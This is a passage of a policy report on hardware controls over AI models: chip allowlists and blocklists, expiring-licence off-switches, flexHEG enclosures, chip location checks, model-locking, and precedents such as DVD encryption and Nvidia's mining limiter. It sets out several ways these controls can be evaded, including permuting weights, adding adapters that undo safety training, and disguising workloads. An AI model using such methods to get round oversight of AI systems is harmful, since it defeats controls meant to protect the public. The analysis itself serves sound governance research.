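The more important limit is that none of the tools is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Ansari finds that they work when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. Fine-tuning removes the restrictions built into the model, though outside controls such as closing an account can survive it.

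Ansari's analysis separates the developer, whoever runs the model, the user and whoever fine-tunes it. On a rented server with downloaded weights, the last three are often the same person. A tool that relies on whoever runs the model to report bad users would then rely on bad users to report themselves. The cloud company that owns the hardware can still act from outside the server, but with roughly the information it needs to bill the customer. Ansari treats models on people's own hardware as a limit on what his ratings cover, because no cloud company is involved.

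## Could a chip refuse to run a model that has not been approved?

Engineers could probably build a chip that refuses to run unapproved models, but it would be hard to identify which model the chip was running. A tiny change to a model's weights is enough to evade a list of banned models. A list of approved models is harder to evade, but it would also stop people from fine-tuning models on their own machines. The most detailed designs avoid this problem by controlling who may use a chip, where it is or how many chips can work together, and they mostly leave the choice of model to the owner.

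The idea is still attractive because an owned server or a gaming PC always has a chip, even when there is no cloud company that could check the customer.

### How the check would work

Data-centre chips already refuse some software. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes how NVIDIA's H100 verifies the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, using keys fused into it at the factory. A similar check on a model would take four steps:

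1. The user's program copies the weights from the disk towards the chip's memory.
2. A security processor on or beside the chip computes a fingerprint of the weights.
3. It looks for the fingerprint on a list that a regulator or the manufacturer has signed.
4. If the list permits the model, the processor lets the chip run it.

Speed isn't the obstacle to having a chip check a model's weights before running it. Kimi K3's weights take up 195 GB per chip on an eight-chip server, so a processor that fingerprints 10 GB a second would finish in about 20 seconds.

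The chip would then have to block changes to the weights, or the user could load an approved model and overwrite it. It would also have to check for adapters. A common fine-tuning method leaves the original weights unchanged and stores its changes in one of these small separate files, which the software combines with the model as it runs. If the chip fingerprinted only the main file, a model whose adapter undoes its safety training would pass as the approved original.

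### One changed weight makes a new file

A blocklist, like a cloud company's search for known weight files, misses copies that have been changed even slightly. Suppose a regulator bans a model with 30 billion parameters, and a user changes one of its weights from 0.120 to 0.121. Nobody could tell the difference from the answers, but about half of the 256 binary digits in a standard fingerprint change, so the chip no longer finds the model on the list. Quantized and fine-tuned copies also get past the blocklist, even if their makers weren't trying to evade the ban.

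A user can even change most of the file without changing the model's behaviour. In simplified form, one layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights W₁, applies a simple function σ to each resulting number separately, and multiplies the results by a second table, W₂. If P puts the rows of W₁ in a different order and Pᵀ rearranges the columns of W₂ to match, then

W₂ σ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x)

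The two sides give the same answer, apart from tiny rounding differences, but the files are different. A layer with only ten intermediate numbers has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and real layers have thousands of intermediate numbers. A short script could therefore give every downloader a unique copy without training or loss of quality.

The chip could look for a looser match instead. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a measure of overall similarity would catch many variants that weren't made to evade it. But someone who knew the measure could keep altering the file until it passed. A looser match would also catch harmless variants of the banned model, such as one retrained to be safer.

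An allowlist solves this by blocking every model that isn't on it, but a very large number of models would then need review. Gomes cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, many of them modified versions of others. At one hour per review, checking them all would take 1,000 people a year. Private models would be a worse problem. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient records would have to hand over the new weights for approval before using them, because a reviewer can't tell what a model does from its fingerprint alone.

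Exempting training from the allowlist wouldn't work either. Training would need an exemption because the weights change at every step, and no list could include every version. But each step begins by running the model on some text, so a chip that allows unapproved models during training also allows unapproved inference.

A third option is a licence to use the chip that expires unless someone renews it. The licence applies to the chip itself, so the chip doesn't need to recognise any model.

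| | Allowlist | Blocklist | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered copy of a banned model | refused | runs | runs while the licence lasts |
| Harmless model that the owner fine-tuned | refused until approved | runs | runs while the licence lasts |
| Chip that stays offline | keeps running models on its old list | misses later bans | stops unless someone delivers a new licence |

### A chip sees only arithmetic

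Both lists also depend on the chip detecting when it is loading a language model. A graphics chip receives a stream of numbers and instructions, and most of the instructions are for multiplying tables of numbers. Games use the same operations to sharpen images, and scientists use them to simulate weather and molecules. A user could load the weights without declaring them as a model.

The chip could be programmed to guess what it is running from the pattern of work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but those classifiers used readings from whole clusters in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested them on disguised workloads. Telling one language model from another would be even harder.

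The remaining option is for the chip to run only approved programs, as a games console does. That would close most of the gap, because an approved program could be made to report accurately which weights it loads. But nobody could run their own software on the chip without permission, which would rule out most research and a lot of ordinary business.

### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design for an expiring licence. The design places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as sending data left or right, and has a counter for how much work the owner may still do. The counter starts at zero when the chip powers on, so the chip needs a licence before it can do anything. Each operation lowers the counter by one, and the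 block stops working when the counter reaches zero.

To raise the counter, the block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The owner sends the nonce to an authoriser, possibly a regulator, which signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds to the counter. A copied licence is useless because the next nonce will be different. With 128-bit nonces, Petrie puts the chance of one matching any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10^-25.

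The chip therefore stops by default. Petrie chose this because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building without internet access.

A block needs roughly 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Stealing a secret from the chip wouldn't help, because the main design stores only a public key, which can check licences but not create them.

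This would probably work against a hobbyist, and perhaps against much better-funded attackers. But Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, and the paper leaves open how the authoriser decides whom to license. A licence covers an amount of work by a particular chip and doesn't specify a model. If the owner of one server has a valid licence, the server will run Kimi K3 with or without its safety training.

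The licence would still give a government a power it currently lacks. If police learned that someone was using a particular server for attacks, the authoriser could stop renewing the server's licences, even if nobody knew where it was. But the police would first have to discover the attacks and link them to the right chips.

Ansari also describes a milder scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. For inference, it matters what exactly the chip slows down. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB of memory a second, so with a 60 GB model (30 billion parameters at 16 bits) it can write at most about 56 tokens a second for one user. That takes about

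56 × 60 billion ≈ 3.4 trillion operations a second

while 1% of the chip's normal speed is 9.9 trillion. If the limit applied only to arithmetic, the user would wait longer while the model read a long prompt, but the model could write its answer at nearly full speed. If the limit applied to memory as well, the chip would write about one token every two seconds. That is too slow for a business, but it still adds up to 48,000 tokens a day, and a patient person with a few dangerous questions might put up with it.

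### A guard beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, come closer to a real check on models. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, secure processor. Everything that goes into or out of the AI chip passes through the secure processor, which can read, block or encrypt it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secrets stored inside and permanently disables the chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. *Memo* (2024), a short companion paper, suggests using nanothermite, an incendiary material, to disable the chip, and batteries to keep the sensors running if the power is cut.

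The secure processor is programmable, so regulators could in principle add a rule that compares a model's weights with a list. That rule would face the same fingerprint problem as on any other chip. The designers' examples are mostly about training, such as a cap on total operations or the amount of data. They also mention requiring a licence for computations of a certain size. None of their examples involves a list of models a chip may run.

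The design protects privacy fairly well. The secure processor applies the rules locally, sends nothing out without the owner's review, and should be able to work on a machine with no network connection.

FlexHEG is also far from finished. The *Memo* expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The interim report describes work on a proof of concept made from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements. In April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEG as "requires R&D", the category for plausible ideas without a working prototype. He notes that nobody has published how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

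Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms, and none of them is a chip that checks weights against a list before running them. The ones he considers ready to use are mostly administrative, such as billing records, inspections and export controls. He says that on-chip metering and off-switches need more research, and that a system requiring several governments to jointly approve a training run is speculative.

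Gomes, who wants governments to accept open weights and govern the hardware instead, proposes three starting rules for such chips. They would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to verified machines, and check in with an authority at regular intervals. The first rule would miss the fine-tuning that worries safety researchers most. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10,000 tokens, a generous allowance for the ten examples that Qi and colleagues used, takes

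6 × 30 billion × 10,000 = 1.8 × 10^15 operations

An eight-B300 server could do that in about a fifth of a second. A threshold low enough to record it would also record almost everything else the server does.

### Finding out where a chip is

Checking a chip's location is much more practical, because existing chips can already do it. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the reply time *t* sets a limit on the distance *d*:

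d ≤ 300 km × t ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, because light would need 25 milliseconds for the round trip. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to get the chip's signing key and answer from a machine near the server.

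Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen trusted servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It expects the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and recommends combining it with physical inspections.

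Nvidia already has such software. In December 2025, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that the company was adding location tracking for data-centre GPUs and had confirmed there was no kill switch. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the tool's records in its audits.

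Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips within a year of enactment. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would let the department choose among several mechanisms, including location pings and "periodic" audits. Rehman fairly objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first.

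In early December the Chip Security Act's fate depended on negotiations over the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had just backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, but it doesn't say whether the Act is among them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its decision to make Fleet Intelligence mandatory suggests that at least some tracking is feasible.

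Location tracking would help enforce export controls, but it would do nothing about a server that stays in the United States. Even abroad, it would show whether a chip is where it should be, but not which model the chip is running.

### Locking the model instead of the chip

The reverse arrangement, a model that runs only on authorised hardware, already exists in several forms. The most practical uses confidential computing. The developer of a closed model sends the customer encrypted weights, holds the key, and unlocks the weights only after an attestation from the customer's server. A bank could run the model in its own building without sending its data to the developer or ever holding a readable copy of the weights.

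The main difficulty has been scale. Ansari reports that the H100's protected area did not support workloads spread across several GPUs, though NVIDIA planned to add this in its next generation. CPUs have had protected areas for longer, but Gomes cites tests in which GPUs ran DeepSeek models 12 times faster than CPUs on average.

A second approach builds the lock into the model's arithmetic. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, trained networks together with a secret key stored in the chip. Each bit *k* of the key, 0 or 1, determines whether the chip flips the sign of certain intermediate values:

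output = f((−1)^k × z)

where *z* is the value before the function *f* is applied. On a chip without the key, the signs come out wrong and the model becomes much less accurate.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford et al., 2024) tests cheaper methods that need no secret area on the chip. One makes a model perform badly when quantized, so it is hard to use on hardware that needs a compressed copy. Another ties the model to physical features of a chip, such as how many clock cycles a calculation takes. The paper presents these methods as a deterrent, since a thief with enough skill and computing power could still adapt the model.

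All of this protects weights that are still secret. It can't protect Kimi K3, because anyone can already run a plain copy on an ordinary chip.

A developer could publish future models only in a locked version. The *Memo* suggests encrypting weights so that they work only on particular flexHEG devices, and Gomes's second rule would do much the same for the most capable models. This could be a good compromise for customers who mainly want privacy or a fixed cost, since the developer's safeguards would stay in place. But a locked model wouldn't be open-weight by Gomes's definition, because people couldn't freely adapt it. Developers could also still choose to publish unencrypted weights.

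### The chips people already have

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that chips with these controls would take another four years to become widespread. If work started in January 2027, they would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Existing B300s and H100s can already run Kimi K3, and many will presumably still work then.

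Manufacturers could add some controls to existing chips through firmware. The H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, for example. But Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, because engineers designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. An owner who keeps a machine offline could also refuse the firmware update.

Gomes replies that rules don't need to cover every chip to be useful. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also allowed old equipment for years while new production had to meet stricter standards. The comparison works well for training. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, chips sold before the rules changed would make up only a sixteenth of it after four years, and it would be hard to collect enough of them for a frontier training run. The comparison works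 less well for inference, because someone can run a model on one old server. Ozone damage depended on the total amount of chemicals released, while a single private copy of a model may be enough for some kinds of harm.

Consumer hardware is a bigger gap, because these designs are for data-centre accelerators and would not cover a gaming card or laptop that runs a 30-billion-parameter model. Extending them to gaming cards would put a licensing system on computers used mostly for games, and Nvidia's failed attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining on such cards is a discouraging precedent. The rule would also have to cover AMD, Apple, Intel and Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei, or buyers who disliked it could choose another brand. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies make nearly all advanced chips may end before the necessary research is finished.

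Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, argues in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024) that controls on chips share the general limits of compute governance, such as the fact that a given capability needs less computing power over time.

Owners can also attack the hardware directly, since they possess it and can take as long as they like. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a protected area in ordinary processors that researchers have repeatedly broken into. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists resistance to tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the main unsolved problems, along with privacy, cost and the time needed for large-scale deployment.

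Ansari answers that chips need only be tamper-evident, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment. Inspectors can't stop a country from breaking a seal, but they will notice the break. This standard is reasonable for a few hundred large data centres but would do little about a server in a back office that no inspector visits.

Gomes accepts that people will get around some of these controls and compares them to door locks, which are useful even though they don't stop every burglar. He thinks the hardest part is getting chip companies to adopt the controls, and suggests rewarding them with better access to export markets.

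### Who would hold the keys?

Whoever controls the signing keys could stop other people's computers from working. Nvidia objected to this in August 2025, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The flexHEG design partly addresses this objection by being fully open source, so that it contains no secret backdoor. But anyone who stole the keys could still use the public mechanism to disable chips.

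Petrie considers two such disasters. Someone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. The proposed precautions include backups in different countries, separate keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for several days so that a network failure doesn't stop all the chips at once.

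Both designs would also divide control among several parties, such as governments. If *k* of *n* parties must sign, *k* of them can impose a rule and *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. If seven of nine governments must sign, any three could block an update. FlexHEG chips might have to install a signed update every three months to keep working, so those three governments could shut down every chip in the scheme by refusing to sign. Ansari considers such sovereignty concerns the main obstacle to remote shutdown, ahead of the engineering.

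Petrie and colleagues suggest always letting owners return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together, to protect them against shutdowns and increasingly intrusive rules. An owner who disliked a ban on Kimi K3 could then switch to the basic rules and run the model anyway, since one server with eight chips would be well below any limit meant for frontier training.

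## What do copy protection and trusted computing teach about controlling personal computers?

Some manufacturers have spent more than ten years successfully controlling what people do with devices they own, but the conditions that made this possible are mostly missing when someone runs a published model on a gaming card. The most durable locks forced attackers to work on one device at a time, or were tied to an online service that shut out people who broke them. The company enforcing the lock usually made money from it. A downloaded model needs no online service, and Nvidia sells more cards when they can run more kinds of software.

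### Nvidia's mining limiter

The closest precedent is a gaming card designed to slow down one kind of computation. In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because people also wanted them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid users for doing huge numbers of repetitive calculations. A week before the RTX 3060 went on sale that February, Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) announced that the card's driver, the software that lets a computer use it, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. Nvidia also launched separate cards for miners.

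TechPowerUp (2021) reported that, according to an Nvidia spokesman, a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would keep anyone from removing the limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* was sceptical, because miners could break one driver and use it on every RTX 3060.

Nobody had to break the limiter, because Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lacked the full version of it less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 launched. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but numerous other sites already had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia couldn't recall those copies, just as a developer can't recall published model weights.

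Nvidia then put a revised limiter on most of its new cards. In August 2021 the mining company NiceHash found a way to recover 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 it restored full speed on every limited card except two models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. A few weeks later NiceHash got those two to about 90%, as Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB* reported.

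The limiter did reduce miners' earnings. For much of the time before Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, most owners of the newer cards could mine at no more than 70% of full speed, which cut their earnings by 30% before electricity costs. Nvidia needed the limiter to work for only about a year and a half. A regulator worried about a dangerous model would need one to work for much longer, because the model file remains usable indefinitely.

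Language models would also be harder to detect, because they have no fixed pattern like the one Nvidia could look for in Ethereum mining. Miners all had to follow the same algorithm, or the rest of the network would reject their results.

Slowing a model down would achieve less, too. An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB of memory a second, so with a 15 GB model it can write at most

1,792 ÷ 15 ≈ 119 tokens a second

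Half of that is about 60, which is still several times faster than most people read. Someone chatting with a model might therefore not notice a slowdown that would cost a miner half their income.

### DVDs and the problem of one leak

Film studios began encrypting DVDs with the Content Scramble System when the discs were introduced in 1996. Companies that made players needed a licence to get the keys, and the licence required them to prevent copying. In October 1999 a small group that included Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs without a licence. It exploited a weakness in one company's software player.

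The protection lasted about three years, then failed for every DVD. The studios couldn't switch to a new method without making the players people already owned useless for new discs. In 2000 they won an American court case against *2600*, a hacker magazine that had put the program on its website, but anyone who wanted a copy could still find one. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

A player has to decrypt a copy-protected film to show it, so the owner's equipment always contains everything needed to copy the film. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England, Peinado and Willman, argued that some users will always manage to extract a copy. Once they can share it easily, the protection on everyone else's copies hardly matters.

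The studios kept their secret for three years, but open weights are unencrypted from the start, so a regulator trying to stop people from running Kimi K3 would have nothing to keep secret. Every card would have to detect the model and block it.

The film industry has tried recognition as well. Since 2012, licensed Blu-ray players have had to check for Cinavia, an inaudible mark in some films' soundtracks, and mute the sound when they detect an unauthorised copy. The mark is hard to remove and survives even when someone films a cinema screen. But people can play the same copy on a PC with free software that doesn't check for it.

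### Consoles that failed early and one that lasted

A games console normally runs only software that its manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer creates the signature with a secret key, and the console checks it before starting the game. Microsoft's first Xbox went on sale in November 2001, and within about a year hobbyists were running Linux on it.

Sony's PlayStation 3, released in November 2006, resisted hackers for longer. Sony let owners install Linux on it, though with limited access to the graphics chip. In April 2010, after a hacker had announced a partial break, Sony removed this option, citing security. That December a group called fail0verflow showed that a mistake in Sony's signatures exposed secret keys. Others could now sign software that the consoles would accept, and Sony couldn't fully repair the machines it had already sold. Sony sued several of the people involved and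 banned modified consoles from its online network.

The group argued that the PlayStation 3's security had lasted four years largely because hobbyists could already run Linux on the console and had little reason to attack it. They had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the timing is consistent with it.

Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, resisted hacking for more than 12 years. At a conference in March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* calls the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware defences. Schneier (2026) writes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that the attack gives full control of the console and that Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update because it is in the chip itself. But the attack works only on the original 2013 model and is too complex for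 widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*.

This was a success for Microsoft, which had replaced the console in 2020 and had already sold most of the games it would ever sell for it. Hobbyists also had less reason to attack this console, because since 2016 Microsoft has let owners switch it to a developer mode that runs their own programs.

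### Signed software on iPhones

Apple applied the same idea to a general-purpose device. An iPhone normally runs only apps that carry a signature Apple accepts, and for most of its history nearly all of them came from Apple's own store. People broke into the first iPhone within weeks of its launch in 2007 and kept finding ways into later versions, a practice called jailbreaking. Apple fixed the flaws in updates, and its servers have to approve each installation of the operating system, so owners usually can't go back to an older version with a known flaw. Public jailbreaks for new models have become rare.

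Regulators have loosened Apple's control over iPhone apps more than hackers have. Since March 2024, EU law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, although Apple still checks the apps they offer.

The iPhone is the best example of a personal computer whose maker decides what it runs, but Apple's signature covers an app, not every file the app later opens. The App Store already carries apps that let people download open weights and run them on the phone, and Apple reviews these apps without reviewing the weights. To control which models people run, Apple would have to ban all such apps or inspect every file people load into them.

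### Trusted computing

Around 2000, a group of companies including Intel, IBM and Microsoft began designing a way for ordinary PCs to prove what software they were running. This approach, called trusted computing, relies on a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and records how the computer started.

The record works through measured boot. Each program in the start-up sequence computes a fingerprint of the next one and sends it to the TPM before starting it. The TPM combines the fingerprint with the value it already holds:

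new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program)

The hash is the same kind of calculation that produces the fingerprints. Software can add to the record but can't set it to a chosen value, so a change to any program in the sequence leads to a different final value. The TPM doesn't stop the altered program from running. To request an attestation, an outside service sends a random number, which the TPM signs together with the recorded values. The TPM can also seal data by releasing the key only if the record matches an expected value.

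In 2002 Microsoft announced a more ambitious plan, called Palladium, to divide a PC into ordinary Windows and a protected area whose memory Windows couldn't read. A bank could have used this to protect a customer's account from viruses, and a film studio could have refused to send a film to any PC without an approved player.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, objected that trusted computing moved control of the PC from its owner to software companies. In his *"Trusted Computing" Frequently Asked Questions*, he warned that a company could lock customers' documents so that rival programs couldn't open them, and that courts or governments could order a file deleted or blocked on people's PCs. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002) and feared that PCs would eventually refuse to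 run free software.

Microsoft replied that Palladium would be optional and that existing programs would keep working. In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, proposed a compromise that would let owners make their PC attest to software it wasn't running. This would keep the protection against viruses but prevent outsiders from dictating what people ran. It would also have made attestation useless to film studios, and the industry didn't adopt it.

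Microsoft scaled Palladium back from 2004 on, and the main part that reached customers was BitLocker, which encrypts a PC's disk. TPMs became standard, and Windows 11 has officially required one since its release in 2021. People mostly use them without noticing, for disk encryption and logging in. Employers use attestation to keep altered laptops off their networks, and the online game *Valorant* requires a TPM on Windows 11 to help prevent cheating.

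Anderson and Stallman were right about what the technology made possible, though their worst fears for PCs haven't come true. Others can use attestation to control what an owner does with a PC when they can withhold something the owner wants. A game company can refuse to let an altered PC join a match, but a model on the owner's disk keeps working whatever the TPM has recorded. A government could in principle make internet providers demand an attestation before connecting a PC, but the owner could then run the model on a second machine that never goes online.

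### When does control over a device last?

| Control | How long it held | Did one break serve everyone? | What an owner lost by breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | about 3 years | yes | nothing |
| Nvidia's limiter | weeks on the first card, about a year on most others | yes | nothing |
| PlayStation 3 | about 4 years | largely | online play, if Sony noticed |
| Xbox One | over 12 years | no, each console needs skilled work | online play, if Microsoft noticed |
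| iPhone | weeks at first, much longer now | until Apple's next update | easy access to updates, and some banking apps |

Nvidia could avoid its 2021 mistake by putting a check for forbidden models in the chip instead of the driver. To disable the check, attackers would then have to work on each card separately, as with the Xbox One, but they could get around it by altering the model instead. A console refuses to run a game if even one byte has changed, because the change invalidates the game's signature. A general-purpose card has to run unsigned files, so one altered copy of the model on a download site would work on every card.

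Microsoft announced in June 2013 that the Xbox One would have to connect to the internet every 24 hours to keep playing games. Customers protested, and the company dropped the plan within two weeks. A gaming graphics card that stopped working without a regular connection would probably face at least as much opposition, and it would be useless in the many labs and factories that keep their computers offline.

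A company has more reason to maintain a restriction when it gains from enforcing it. Console makers often earn little on the machine and depend on game sales, and Apple takes a commission on many purchases in apps, so both have good reason to keep fixing flaws for years. Nvidia also stood to gain from its mining limiter, which pleased gamers and gave miners a reason to buy its other cards. It has no such reason to stop people from running open models, since it advertises its gaming cards for that use and led the industry's July letter in favour of open weights. A law could force Nvidia to add a check, but it would be harder to make the company work as hard at maintaining it as Apple and the console makers do with theirs.

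A lock on one product is less effective when users can switch to an unlocked one. If new Nvidia cards refused to run certain models, people could use an older card, an AMD card or a Mac, and many already own one. Console players had less choice, because many games ran on only one console. Alternatives can also protect a lock. The Xbox One's developer mode probably did so by giving skilled hobbyists a permitted way to do what they wanted. Hosted models give some people a similar option, but they don't help those who want privacy or their own fine-tuned model, who are also the people most likely to know how to get around a check.

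### Legal support for the locks

Companies rely on law as well as engineering. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and distributing tools designed for that purpose. Someone who deliberately does either for profit can face up to five years in prison for a first offence. The studios used this law against *2600*.

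Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Jailbreaking a phone has been exempt since 2010. Make's *Do You Really Own Your 3D Printer?* (2015) describes that year's requests, which included unlocking phones, using clips from DVDs and repairing devices. The law firm Finnegan notes that the advocacy group Public Knowledge also asked to bypass software that made 3D printers reject other companies' materials. The Librarian granted this with some limits. These exemptions cover people who bypass a lock but generally not those who distribute the tools, so most owners depend on software that may be illegal to offer.

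Section 1201 would be a poor fit for a ban on running a published model. It defines circumvention as bypassing a measure without the copyright owner's authority, and the developer of an open-weight model has given people permission to use it. Nvidia could argue that someone who altered a locked driver had bypassed the protection on Nvidia's own software. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2004, in a case about garage-door openers, that section 1201 covers only bypassing that is reasonably connected to copyright infringement. Other courts have read the law more broadly. A government would probably need a new offence to punish people for getting around a check on models.

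### Printers that refuse to make guns

Two American states recently passed laws that could require 3D printers, which are general-purpose machines, to recognise files for gun parts and block them from printing. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that in 2023 police sent federal authorities nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes, up from about 1,600 in 2017, though nobody knows how many were 3D-printed.

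New York acted first, in its budget law of May 2026. 3D printers sold in the state would have to compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject anything too similar. An expert panel must first recommend standards, and the requirement would start in 2029, or later if the panel finds the technology isn't ready, as Barros Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. A similar bill in Washington state died in March, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

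California's governor signed a weaker law on 26 September. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether the private standards body ASTM International has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If it has, the department has two years to write rules, and a ban on selling printers without blocking technology starts a year later. If ASTM published a standard in time for a July 2027 check and the department took its full two years, the ban would begin in mid-2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking. Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*, says the law is "effectively neutered" without a standard and thinks one is very unlikely.

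An earlier draft would also have made it a crime to disable the blocking technology with intent to make guns, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026), but the final law dropped this. People can still use their existing printers, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, although the ban's wording seems to cover selling them second-hand.

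Critics make much the same technical objections that apply to AI chips. EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) explains that a printer receives a long list of movements, such as moving between two points while pushing out plastic, with no description of the finished object. One simple rectangular part took 173,490 lines. Most printers' computers are too weak to reconstruct the shape, so manufacturers would have to send every design to an online service or make the printer accept instructions only from approved software. EFF also argues that small changes to a design would evade detection, and that once a skilled user had published an altered version, anyone could print it.

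The other worry is false alarms, because a gun barrel can look like a pipe, and film props and toys resemble guns on purpose. Printers and scanners that refuse to copy banknotes avoid this problem because a currency has a fixed design, while gun parts can take many shapes, as Fabbaloo's *EFF Criticizes Proposed US Laws Mandating Software Controls on 3D Printers* points out. Altering a banknote enough to get past the scanner also makes it a worse forgery.

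Supporters have some evidence. Julian Chultarsky, who works for a company that sells shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready for this use. A gun part also has to fit the parts around it, which limits how far a designer can change it, though no similar limit applies to someone reordering a model's weights. Even so, Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' efforts, told Lieb that "it's not going to work".

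The better argument for blocking is that it can help without stopping everyone. Barros Farrar notes that laws have changed people's behaviour by removing the easiest option, and a teenager who downloads a gun file on impulse may give up when the printer won't print it. A check on models could similarly stop someone who downloads a banned model and runs it unchanged. But a person with a gaming card would probably download a volunteer's compressed copy anyway, which a blocklist would miss.

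## Can volunteers pool home computers to run a large model?

Volunteers have been running large models on pooled computers since 2022, but a single conversation over the internet is slow, and strangers in the network may be able to read it. One rented server works better for anyone who can pay for it. Linking several PCs in one building also works much better than linking computers in separate homes, and it needs no data-centre chips.

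### One model in many slices

A language model processes each token through a fixed sequence of layers. The simplest way to split a model is to give each machine a run of consecutive layers. Petals, the network that showed this could work over the internet, does so in four steps, which Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, describe:

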